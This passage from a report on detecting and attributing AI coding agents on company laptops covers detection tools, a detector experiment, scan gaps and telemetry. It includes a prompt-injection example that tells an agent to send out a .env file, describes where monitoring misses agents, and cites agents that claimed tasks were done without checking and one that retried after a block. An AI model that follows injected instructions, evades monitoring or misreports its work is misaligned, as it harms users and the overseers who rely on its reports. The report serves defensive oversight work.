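| A subagent | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| A user, device and agent type (Defender's unit) | 10 + 6 | 16 |
| An installation | 14 + 6 | 20 |
| An open session | 17 + 4 | 21 |
| A running agent process | 17 + 24 | 41 |
| A configured MCP server | 30 + 12 | 42 |
| A running MCP server | 51 + 8 | 59 |

All these totals describe the same laptops on the same afternoon. By midnight, the engineers have closed everything, so no sessions, subagents or processes are running, but the 20 installations remain.

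The best unit depends on what the company wants to do. To replace a faulty version of Claude Code, it needs to count installations, because Defender's 16 entries would hide four of the copies. Defender's unit is better for finding out whose credentials agents can use, since it includes the user. A published total, such as CrowdStrike's 18,000 agents at one company, is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated.

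Microsoft's own products may count agents differently. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* describes a Microsoft registry that supports more than 20 "types of local agents", including MCP servers. Defender instead shows MCP servers in the details of the agent that uses them. If the registry gave each configured server its own entry, the team's count would rise from 16 agents to 58.

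A count also depends on whether it includes inactive and removed agents. Agent Detector, the open-source Windows tool that Canale and Soulis built, reports one finding per tool and user, much as Defender does. It grades each finding as active, recent (used in the past 30 days), installed, or residue (files left behind by a removed tool). On Canale's workstation it found three active tools, one recent, one installed and three residues, so the total for one person on one computer could be anywhere from three to eight, depending on which grades are counted.

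A tool can be "active" when no one is using it. With administrator rights, the detector also found two background services, one for Claude Desktop and one for Codex, that run whether or not anyone opens the application.

### The traces an agent leaves

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence of an agent on a Windows laptop into six layers. They compared the traces left by Claude Code, which was already in use on the workstation, with those left by a short Python script they wrote to imitate a home-made agent.

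| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, location, publisher's digital signature | `claude.exe` in a known location | None; Windows shows only `python.exe` |
| Runtime structure | Command line, parent and child processes | Ran two kinds of shell | Ran a shell |
| Network | Connections and the services they lead to | Connected to Anthropic's API | Connected to Anthropic's API |
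| Installation | Records of programs, extensions and packages | A VS Code extension in two versions, an npm package and a launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP server definitions | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Windows' records of past programs, dates on history folders | Date of last activity in its project history | None |

The script's two traces exist only while it runs. Afterwards, Windows may have a record that `python.exe` ran, but any other Python program could leave the same record. Claude Code remains easy to find after the user closes it. A tool that counts each installation record separately could even overcount it, since the workstation had four such records for what its owner would call one agent.

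Canale and Soulis also divide the software into nine classes. The last column of the table lists the layers where they expect the clearest evidence of each class.

| Class | Examples | Clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Aider | All layers except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT | All layers except runtime structure |
| Editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro | All layers except runtime structure |
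| Agents and assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
| Agentic browsers and AI browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Runtime structure, network |
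| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime structure, configuration |

Some of this software is not strictly an agent. Ollama supplies a model and an MCP server supplies tools, but neither chooses actions. A company may still want to list them, because an agent can depend on both. The list will then probably count the same setup several times, because the classes overlap. For example, Claude Code can run inside VS Code, start several MCP servers and reach its model through another company's service.

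### What each instrument can detect

Most companies already have some software that could reveal agents. The ratings in the next table come from Canale and Soulis, who based them on how each kind of tool works rather than on tests of individual products. They also built a detector to find what these tools miss, so they have an interest in the comparison, though the reasons they give are easy to check.

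| Instrument | What it reads | What it reports | Home-made agents | Local models | Laptops off the company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web proxy or cloud-application discovery | Traffic logs | Online services contacted | Partly | No | Partly |
| Traffic analysis | Size and timing of encrypted messages | A probable agent, model or topic | Partly | No | No |
| Software inventory | Files and Windows' registry | Installed products | No | Partly | Yes |
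| Search for named agents | Processes and settings files | Known agents, with their user and device | No | Partly | Yes |

A web proxy is a server through which a company routes its employees' web traffic. Cloud-application discovery matches the proxy's logs against a catalogue of online services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, including model providers and MCP servers, and its discovery tool cannot find an application that isn't listed.

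These logs show that a laptop contacted Anthropic's API but not which program did so. If a company has approved Claude Code, a home-made script that calls the same API looks the same in the logs. When an agent uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, the log contains the aggregator's name whichever model the agent used. A laptop at home may bypass the proxy unless it runs the proxy's software, and an agent that uses a model running on the laptop doesn't have to send anything through the proxy.

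Encryption is also hiding some of the information that network tools rely on. Encrypted Client Hello, an internet standard published in March 2026, hides the name of the server a program is contacting. According to the standard, outsiders may still be able to identify the server if they can see its IP address or the DNS lookup for it.

Traffic analysis works without the name. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing, and the way a model sends its answer piece by piece produces a recognisable pattern. Canale and Soulis cite a system called AgentPrint that identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

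To use this method, a company would have to record traffic along its route and train a system to recognise each agent. It would get only a probability, not the name of the user or the program. The method could also invade staff privacy by revealing what they asked about, which an employer doesn't need to know to identify their tools. In research by Roy Weiss and colleagues, also cited by Canale and Soulis, similar analysis revealed the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses.

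A software inventory scans the laptop itself, so it works wherever the laptop is. It lists the products it finds but usually doesn't show whether anyone uses them. ServiceNow, which sells IT management software, explains in *Running process-based discovery* that its file-based inventory scans standard program folders and can miss tools that users install in their own folders, where many command-line agents are. The company therefore added a method that also finds software from running processes.

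This method's coverage depends on the inventory program's privileges. According to ServiceNow's *Running process-based discovery platform coverage and properties*, it covers every process on Windows if the program runs as Local System, a powerful built-in account. On Linux, by default, it covers only processes running under the program's own account. A coding agent runs under the employee's account, so the default would miss it. Even with full coverage, finding a Python interpreter in someone's home folder does not show that any of the scripts it runs is an agent.

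### Microsoft Defender's search for named agents

Defender's discovery feature searches for specific agents by name, and Microsoft has expanded it quickly. In May 2026 Microsoft was starting with one agent, OpenClaw, and said that Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, would follow. In June it released a preview that covered coding agents, editor extensions and desktop assistants on Windows. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced that the feature had left preview in October. Releasebot's collection of the company's release notes, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes*, lists the feature's current coverage as Windows and macOS.

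A list from the preview has 23 entries, three of which are forms of Codex (the command-line agent, the desktop application and the VS Code extension). By November the number had grown to 60 types of local agent on Windows, with 65 planned, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), a summary of a report by the security news site Dark Reading. Some of that growth may come from how Microsoft counts types, since the November figure covers a wider set of products, including its agent registry.

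For each agent, Microsoft shows the version, process, user, device and configured MCP servers. It also shows when Defender first detected the agent and whether the user has set it to approve its own actions. An administrator can then trace what the agent might reach, using searches supplied by Microsoft that link the agent to its laptop, the laptop to the people with credentials on it, and those people to the systems they can use. Some of these searches specifically find systems that the company has marked as critical or that hold sensitive data.

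The result is an estimate of reach based on the permissions in Microsoft's records. Those records may lack a token for an outside service that someone saved in a project file, such as the Railway token in the PocketOS case. They may also link an agent to someone who has credentials on the laptop but has never run the agent.

The preview required Plan 2, one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, and Defender had to be the laptop's active antivirus program. A company that used another firm's antivirus might therefore have had no list at all. The discovery feature raised no alerts, and Microsoft offers separate features for blocking.

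CrowdStrike says the inventory in Falcon Guardian includes dormant agents as well as running ones. Microsoft's documentation, as Canale and Soulis quote it, describes a method that identifies an agent when Defender observes "the agent's process running". An agent that someone installed and forgot could therefore appear in CrowdStrike's inventory but not in Microsoft's, so two companies with identical laptops could report different totals.

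Several kinds of agent remain difficult for Defender to find:

- **Home-made agents.** Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in Microsoft's documentation for detecting an agent that is not a named product.
- **Agents on Linux.** Defender began supporting Linux desktops in December 2026, but the release note for agent discovery mentions only Windows and macOS.
- **Agents in virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own processes and files, which do not appear in the laptop's own lists. The common case on Windows is WSL 2, the current version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Microsoft offers a plug-in that lets Defender look inside it, but agent discovery there is still in preview.
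- **Agents in the cloud.** Microsoft lists these under a separate tab from local agents. Those built on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Anthropic's Claude appear only after the company connects the platform, a preview feature described in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). An agent that an employee runs through a personal cloud account would probably stay off the list.

### Catalogue drift

Any tool that searches for known agents needs a catalogue of their names, folders and network addresses. AI companies change these details often, so a catalogue may be out of date a month later, a problem Canale and Soulis call drift.

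Canale and Soulis found one example on Canale's workstation, where Agent Detector reported leftovers of Copilot CLI even though the computer did not have it. Copilot CLI keeps files in a folder named `~/.copilot`, so the detector treated that folder as evidence of the agent. But the version of Copilot built into VS Code had started using the same folder. Canale and Soulis then removed the folder from the evidence for Copilot CLI.

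The error did little harm because Agent Detector does not notify users about leftovers. A stricter tool might have treated the folder as proof of installation. In a company that allowed Copilot in VS Code but not on the command line, it could have wrongly flagged employees who were following the rule.

A detector can also miss agents when its catalogue of known tools and addresses is out of date. The catalogue that Canale and Soulis evaluated in November 2026 has signatures for 39 tools and 184 entries for the online services that agents contact. An earlier version lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic publishes for its API. OpenClaw appeared after they had designed the catalogue, and until someone adds a signature for it, only the detector's general rules can find it. They conclude that a company has to maintain such a catalogue continuously, as it would antivirus signatures.

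When a detection tool's catalogue expands, its agent count can rise even if nobody has installed anything new. In May 2026, when Microsoft's list contained only OpenClaw, the ten laptops in the invented example would have produced no entries. Once Microsoft added Claude Code and Cursor, the same installations would have produced 16. A company that wants to know whether its agents are multiplying has to separate new agents from old ones that its software has only just started to detect.

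### The estimate that security teams see a third of AI use

In August 2026, Snyk claimed in *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* that most security programmes see "roughly a third" of their organisation's real AI footprint. Canale and Soulis repeat the claim as evidence that companies fail to find most unapproved tools, but it is weak evidence because Snyk did not examine laptops or compare its findings with any security team's records.

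Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories from more than 3,000 customer accounts. It counted the language models the code used, then added the surrounding components, such as agent frameworks, MCP servers, databases and datasets. The full count was about three times the number of models. Snyk assumes that a typical security team lists only models, so the team would see about a third of the total.

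An application with one model, one framework and one dataset would fit this ratio exactly. A team that recorded only the model would count as seeing a third of the application, even if it knew all about the rest, and a team with no list would count as seeing none of it. Snyk also reports the same ratio in every region it measured. This is easier to explain if the ratio reflects how developers build AI applications than if it reflects how well security teams work.

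Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) describes the result more carefully, as a detected footprint about three times larger than model inventories alone indicated. This figure can help a company decide what to include in an inventory of its own code, but it doesn't cover Claude Code on an engineer's laptop or a script that never entered a repository.

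To measure what security teams miss on laptops, researchers would have to search a sample of machines thoroughly and compare what they find with the company's own list. Canale and Soulis have proposed, but not yet run, a trial of their detector on a group of employees' laptops. The trial would at least show how common unapproved agents are.

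## Detecting agents that are not known products

A home-made agent, such as a short Python script that calls a model in a loop, does not appear in Defender's inventory, because Microsoft lists only the agents it supports by name. Microsoft could hardly add such a script, since it may exist on only one laptop and its author may rewrite it next week. If another agent wrote the script, even the employee who runs it may not think of it as an agent.

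### Watching behaviour instead of names

Security companies have faced a similar problem with new malware, which also has no known name. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software deals with it by recording what programs do on a computer and checking their behaviour against rules. For instance, a word processor that starts a command line may have opened a malicious document.

An agent also seems to behave distinctively, since it keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between replies. Canale and Soulis turned this pattern into two rules so that they could test it:

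- The narrow rule flags an interpreter (a program such as Python or Node.js that runs scripts) if it has an open connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and has started a shell, either directly or through a child process.
- The broad rule flags any program that does both.

Ordinary development work also fits this pattern. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. On Canale's workstation, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged VS Code, which has a built-in terminal, and `explorer.exe`, the program behind the Windows desktop.

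Existing EDR rules don't identify these agents, because they react to actions that resemble an attack, whoever or whatever performs them. Sophos examined a week of rule hits from June 2026 triggered by activity that AI agents had started on customers' Windows machines. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the hits that blocked something involved access to credentials. In one case, Claude Code was using a browser-automation skill that decrypted the browser's saved credentials, which Sophos considers almost certainly benign. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos's software blocked the attempt, then blocked Codex again when it tried a second such tool.

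An agent that only edits files and runs tests might not trigger any of these rules. If a home-made agent did trigger one, the alert would list it as a Python script, and an analyst would still have to work out that a model was choosing its commands.

### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program into identity and behaviour. Identity is anything that names a product or service, such as a publisher, a package name or a website address. Behaviour is everything else, including the kinds of process the program starts and the number, length and timing of its connections. They count generic names such as `python.exe` as behaviour, because these show what kind of program is running but not which product it is.

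Take an agent that contacts a model's API every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. Now change only the address, so that the same program contacts the public index of Python packages instead. The second program is ordinary automation, and Canale and Soulis call it the agent's behavioural twin. Write b(p) for everything observable about the behaviour of a program p. For the agent a, its twin t and any detector f that uses behaviour alone:

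b(a) = b(t), so f(b(a)) = f(b(t))

The detector must give both programs the same verdict. It either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin.

Canale and Soulis themselves call this statement trivial, and its logic is hard to dispute. How much it matters in practice depends on how many harmless programs are near-twins of an agent. The `npm install` command is not an exact twin of any agent, but it is close enough to trigger both rules.

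Real agents may also differ from real automation in ways that the two rules don't use. A model usually sends its answer in many small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after an answer ends. A detector could use these behaviours without knowing which service the program contacts. Canale and Soulis accept this but leave such a detector to future work.

Traffic analysis can already distinguish agents and models by the timing and size of their traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, which was trained to recognise 50 agents. Its median F1 score stayed above 0.80 even when the test included agents it had not seen before. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the success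 rates for each model) in identifying which of ten models had produced a stream of traffic.

Finer distinctions, such as whether an agent's task is harmful, are harder to make. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent sessions and tested 13 methods of separating harmful tasks from harmless ones. Every method was right more than 90% of the time, but a method that called every session harmless would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test sessions were harmless. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the harmful sessions.

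All three studies compare AI traffic with other AI traffic. None tests agents against package installers, backup scripts or other ordinary automation, so it remains unknown whether timing would distinguish an agent from these similar programs.

### How Agent Detector combines behaviour with identity

Agent Detector first identifies the service that a program contacts and only then considers behaviour. It runs two minutes after each login and then every hour, and a scan takes about 0.15 seconds. It reads records that Windows already keeps, sends nothing over the network and does not read prompts or conversations. A scan goes as follows:

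1. The detector lists the running processes and their open connections. Windows records which process owns each connection and the numerical address at the other end, but not the name of the service.
2. It matches those addresses to model services. When a program looks up a name such as `api.openai.com`, Windows keeps the answer for a short time in the DNS cache, its record of recent name lookups. The detector checks the cache for the services in its catalogue and notes their addresses. It also recognises the address ranges that Anthropic publishes for its API, which need no lookup record. It ignores web browsers, because a company can monitor those through its web proxy.
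3. For each process connected to a model service, it checks whether a shell or interpreter is among the process's children or grandchildren. If so, it reports a probable agent.
4. It adds evidence that can remain when an agent is idle, such as settings files, installed packages and Windows' history of past programs. It also looks for MCP servers, automated browsers, models running on the laptop, and settings that send model requests to an address outside the catalogue.
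5. It combines the evidence for each tool and user into one finding and gives the finding a level and a confidence.

The level shows the extent of the tool's presence, from leftover files to a running process. The confidence shows how reliable the identification is. An installation path or a publisher's verified signature gives high confidence, while behaviour or a configuration setting gives medium. A connection alone gives medium confidence if the address belongs only to a model provider, as Anthropic's does. Many other providers use a content-delivery network and share its addresses with unrelated websites, so a connection to one of these addresses gives only low confidence. Only findings of medium or high confidence can lead to a notice on the user's screen.

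The same home-made script can therefore produce different findings depending on its API provider. The detector reports a script connected to Anthropic's API with medium confidence even if it never starts a shell, but for one connected to OpenAI's API, the scan must also find a shell.

### The experiment

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows 11 workstation with 24 main test cases:

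- **Twelve synthetic agents**, written in Python, Node.js or PowerShell. Most kept a connection to a real model API, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The API returned an error, so no model was actually choosing the commands.
- **Three AI components** that are not agents by themselves: an MCP server, a program that loads software for running models, and a script that calls a model but has no tools.
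- **Nine harmless workloads.** Three were behavioural twins of agents in the first group, and five were ordinary developer tasks, including `npm install`. The ninth was a script that ran the version-control program git and had inherited a setting with a model service's address.

Each case had eight seconds to settle, followed by 24 seconds of observation, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The two behavioural rules, and a simple detector that recognised only the file names of known products, checked about once a second. Canale and Soulis repeated everything five times and counted the result that occurred in most runs.

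| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

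Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. Both measures exclude the three AI components. Agent Detector flagged all three, and each behavioural rule flagged only one, the MCP server.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Both missed the agent that used a model running on the laptop and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The narrow rule also missed a third agent because the agent's interpreter was not on the rule's list.

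The rules' precision depends heavily on which harmless workloads are included. Without the three twins, the narrow rule would have flagged nine agents and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 0.90, and the broad rule would have scored 0.91. With more twins, both would have scored lower. The experiment confirms that these rules cannot distinguish an agent from its twin, but their false-alarm rate on a real laptop would depend on what its owner runs.

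Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers had already fixed faults that five of the cases exposed in earlier versions. One version wrongly flagged the git script. The next missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks, because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. The developers first blamed a lack of administrator rights, and found the real cause only when a run with those rights also failed. These five cases show that the fixes work, but not how the detector would handle unfamiliar programs. It also classified the other eight agents and eight harmless workloads correctly, but its developers designed those cases themselves.

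The experiment is also too small to rank the detectors, because Agent Detector's intervals overlap with those of both behavioural rules. Even if the nine harmless workloads were a random sample of ordinary work, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in three.

Agent Detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. One was connected to OpenAI, and its lookup record sometimes expired before the first scan. The other connected only intermittently. In five further runs with administrator rights, the detector found the OpenAI agent every time but never found the intermittent one, which reduced the total to 11 of 12. Canale and Soulis attribute both differences to timing, not to the extra rights.

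### The limits of periodic scans

Every scan in the experiment ran within seconds of the agent's start, but an hourly scan is much less likely to coincide with an agent's activity. Canale and Soulis measured the effect with an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. They scanned the workstation 40 times at random intervals. The agent had an open connection during 18 scans, and the detector reported it in 15, or 38% of all scans (95% interval 23% to 54%). Only four scans found both a connection and a shell. If the same agent had used a provider on a content-delivery network, about one scan in ten would have reported it with medium confidence.

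Suppose an employee uses such an agent for 20 minutes each working day. An hourly scan has a one-in-three chance of running during those 20 minutes and, if it does, a 38% chance of finding the agent, so the daily chance of detection is about one in eight. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one detection is about 93%, provided that the timing varies from day to day. That chance is only about half if the provider is on a content-delivery network. Hourly scans are therefore a poor guide to what is running now, but they can gradually show who uses an agent regularly.

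A detector that relies on lookup records can fail to identify the service behind a long connection, because the record expires and a program that stays connected has no reason to look up the name again. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for six minutes in each of three runs, scanning every 15 seconds. Every connection stayed open, but the detector could identify the service in only 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. OpenAI's records last at most one minute, and the others' last up to five minutes. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one such connection open all afternoon.

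Agents that close idle connections have to look up the name again, which renews the record. In a second test with agents of this kind, the detector identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found an open connection. Published address ranges do not expire, so they avoid the problem, but few providers release them.

The detector misses some agents. A script that runs for five seconds will usually finish between scans, and the detector cannot find agents in virtual machines. It may also fail to link a program to AI if the program uses a model service missing from the catalogue, such as a company's own gateway. Each report lists the gaps that the detector can recognise, such as missing administrator rights, so that administrators don't read an empty result as proof that a laptop has no agents.

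### Continuous telemetry

Software that records events as they happen can capture activity between scans. System Monitor (Sysmon), an optional feature of Windows 11, logs activity continuously but does not analyse it, according to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes three kinds of event that would help to find agents: the start of a process, with its parent and full command line; a name lookup by a process; and a new network connection.

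Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags a process if it looks up the domain name of a model service and then starts a shell. Such a rule could catch a script that runs for only five seconds, and the log would still contain the lookup long after the DNS cache had dropped it. Companies that use Microsoft Defender could try something similar, since it lets them search the records it already collects and turn a search into an alert rule.

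The main drawback of these logs is the amount of data, which is why Microsoft leaves Sysmon's connection events off by default. *Sysmon Event ID 22*, a setup guide from Elastic, which sells log-search software, also warns of high data volume unless a company tailors the configuration. The logs do not record an agent's settings or show what is already installed, so a company would still need scans to find agents that nobody is using.

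Continuous logging does not remove the need for identity either, because a rule that ignored the service's name would still flag the twins every time they ran.

Other continuous tools focus on network connections. AgentSonar, an open-source program, records which process contacts which domain and scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to involve AI. Its developer, Knostic, sells tools for controlling agents. Microsoft is previewing a service that looks for agents in internet traffic and identifies the user, device and process behind each one. To find local agents, it requires Microsoft's client on the laptop and TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic. Microsoft's examples of unmanaged local agents, OpenClaw and Ollama, are named products, so it is unclear how well the service would recognise a home-made script.

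*AgentSight* (2025) describes a more detailed method based on eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside an operating system's core. It intercepts an agent's encrypted exchanges with the model and monitors the agent's actions on the computer. An employer could compare the two to check whether a command follows directly from a model's answer, which might distinguish an agent from its twin. But this would also let the employer read employees' conversations, which Agent Detector never does.

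Canale and Soulis did not test continuous telemetry, so their experiment does not show how many more agents telemetry would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

### What a field study would add

Canale and Soulis have proposed a trial in which Agent Detector would run silently for a few weeks, after the company had informed and consulted staff, and would report only total counts for each tool, level and confidence. The results would show how common unapproved agents are and what share of those found have no product name. If nearly all of them were Claude Code or Cursor, a list of products might be enough for many companies. A large share of home-made scripts would justify the extra work of analysing connections and processes.

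The study would also test the detector on software that the detector's developers did not choose, such as data-science notebooks and administrators' scripts. Some of these programs may call a model at one fixed step and then run a fixed command. They would match the probable-agent rule even though the model's output does not affect which command runs. The experiment's nine harmless workloads included no such program.

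Researchers could not tell from total counts which findings were false alarms, so they would have to check a sample with the laptops' users. They would also need a second method, such as continuous logging on some of the same laptops, to estimate how many agents the hourly scans missed.

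## Recording what an agent did, and telling it apart from its user

A detection tool can show that Claude Code is on an engineer's laptop and roughly when it last ran, but not which files the agent changed, which servers it deleted, or whether the engineer did those things by hand. Attribution means finding out which person or agent performed an action. Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that he can audit the access he gives to a person, but with an agent "there is just so much unknown in that process".

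When a request arrives with a valid token, the remote service logs the account that owns the token, so an agent that uses an engineer's saved login appears as the engineer. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) calls such an action indistinguishable from the person's own "in every downstream log". That is slightly too strong, because many logs also record the time, the network address and the name of the program that sent the request. But an agent and its user share a laptop and often the same command-line tools, so those details tend to match too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same problem and recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent.

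A service can label an agent's actions if it can identify the agent. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub's controls with what the providers' contracts say about responsibility. GitHub's audit log has an `actor_is_agent` field, and GitHub's cloud-hosted Copilot agent signs its commits as author, with the engineer as co-author. When an agent pushes from a laptop with the engineer's login, GitHub gets no comparable sign that an agent is involved.

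### One hour in two logs

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a payments program and keeps working in a second terminal window. Over the next hour, the engineer and the agent both use the company's code host and cloud account.

| Time | Who acted | What the service's log contains | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | Agent | The engineer's account pushed a commit | Agent telemetry with the commit's identifier and the push command |
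| 14:19 | Engineer | The engineer's account pushed a commit | A process record of `git` starting from the engineer's own terminal |
| 14:31 | Agent | The engineer's account deleted test server A | Agent telemetry with the full command, or a process record with Claude Code as the parent |
| 14:40 | Engineer | The engineer's account deleted test server B | A process record of the command starting from the engineer's own terminal |
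| 14:52 | A script the agent wrote and ran | The engineer's account read 300 customer documents | Process records that connect Claude Code to the script, and the session transcript for the script's text |

The two pushes look the same in the code host's log, as do the two deletions in the cloud log. The last row might be missing altogether. Amazon's cloud log, for example, includes reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on.

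The first push is the easiest to attribute. Git computes an identifier for every commit from its contents, and Claude Code can include that identifier in its telemetry when the agent makes a commit. An investigator can then match the two records exactly. The match proves that the agent made the commit, but the engineer could still have pushed it by hand. The push command has its own telemetry entry, which shows whether the agent ran it.

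The deletions have no equally exact match, so the investigator has to match them by command and time. For server B there would be no telemetry, which suggests the engineer acted, but only if the export was working and no other agent was running. The process record is better evidence because it directly shows which terminal the command started in.

The script is even harder to trace, because telemetry would contain the command that started it, perhaps `python export.py`, but none of the 300 reads. If the agent had scheduled the script for that night, the operating system would have started it, and Claude Code's telemetry would have no entry for the run.

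Investigators also have limited time. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub keeps pushes in its audit log for seven days and makes them available only to Enterprise Cloud customers, through its API. It keeps records of submitted reviews for 180 days. A company that starts investigating two weeks after a push will still have the commit, but not the log entry for the push, unless it has copied the log elsewhere.

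### Claude Code's telemetry

Claude Code can send a record of its activity to a server the company chooses, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and measurements. The export is off until someone configures it, and even then it leaves out most of the content.

| Setting | What the export contains |
|---|---|
| Export on, nothing else | The user's account, session and time; the length of each prompt; the type of tool, whether it succeeded and how long it took; how the permission was decided |
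| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Also the text of prompts and, unless a separate setting excludes them, the model's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Also commands, file paths, the names of MCP servers and tools, and commit identifiers |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Also file contents and command output, if the company has turned on tracing, a beta feature |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The whole conversation with the model, apart from the model's extended reasoning |

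By default, the entry for 14:31 would show that a shell command ran successfully and took two seconds, but not that it deleted a server. The most important setting for attribution is `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

The permission field shows whether the engineer agreed to the action, by distinguishing a "yes" at a prompt from an automatic decision. Anthropic notes that all automatic decisions have the same label, so the entry does not show whether a saved rule or the session's permission mode allowed the command.

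Administrators can turn on the export for everyone through managed settings, which take priority over an employee's own. Fixing the destination there stops anyone from redirecting the data, but a developer's settings or a project's settings file can still turn the exporters off unless managed settings also fix which ones are active. A project cannot turn the export on or choose where it goes, so a downloaded repository can't use this feature to send an engineer's conversation to a stranger.

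The export attributes every action to the developer, because Claude Code has no service account of its own in a session that a developer starts. The only sign that the agent was involved is that the entry came from Claude Code. If the company reaches the model through an API key or Amazon's Bedrock service, there is no Claude account either, so the entry identifies only the installation and the session, and an administrator has to add the employee's name.

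This evidence comes from the agent's own software. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* counts this as a weakness of conventional logs in general, because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record. But the harness writes the telemetry, not the model. This matters because models' descriptions of their own work are unreliable. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. After editing code, the agents marked 322 tasks as complete, and in 186 of these cases (57.8%) they had run no test or other check between the edit and the claim. The work may still have been correct, but the claim alone is not evidence of that.

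Even the harness's records can overstate what the agent did. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded, but a log of requests alone would show them as changes the agent made.

### Session transcripts

Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the laptop so that the user can resume the session later. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it stores these transcripts in plain text under `~/.claude/projects/` for 30 days by default. Anthropic says they include anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text.

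This is usually the best source for reconstructing a session. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal agent OpenClaw, calls the agent's session transcripts the richest source of evidence in the system because they contain the model's reasoning as well as its tool calls. In the hour described above, only a transcript could show why the agent deleted server A. In the Float Technologies case, investigators used chat logs left on a work laptop to reconstruct the alleged copying of the company's code.

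A transcript is weaker evidence because the agent's software writes it to a folder that the employee's account, and therefore the agent, can change. It also covers only one agent's sessions, so it doesn't show what the engineer typed in another window. The company has to obtain the laptop, or copy the files from it, before the retention period ends. That period is adjustable, and administrators can enforce one setting for everyone. Claude Code deletes expired transcripts only when someone starts it, so a laptop unused for months may still hold old ones.

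### Hooks and Defender's runtime protection

A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the harness passes details of what is happening to another program. Claude Code has hooks for submitted prompts, for each tool call before it runs, and for the result afterwards. The receiving program can be a script on the laptop or a web service, and it can block a tool call. Hooks also run for subagents and include an identifier for each subagent. Administrators can install managed hooks, which an employee's own settings cannot disable.

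A company could use hooks to build a complete record of tool calls outside the agent. Microsoft Defender's runtime protection, still in preview, uses them more narrowly, to check the text at those three points for prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads project documentation containing hidden instructions to open the `.env` file and send its contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's response and stops the agent before any data leaves.

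In block mode, Defender stops the action and notifies the user. In audit mode, it lets the action continue and raises an alert. Microsoft recommends that companies start in audit mode to check Defender's accuracy. It describes each scan as a quick check at one point, not continuous monitoring of the agent. If no injection took place during the invented hour, Defender would raise no alert, so it would not help anyone decide who deleted server A.

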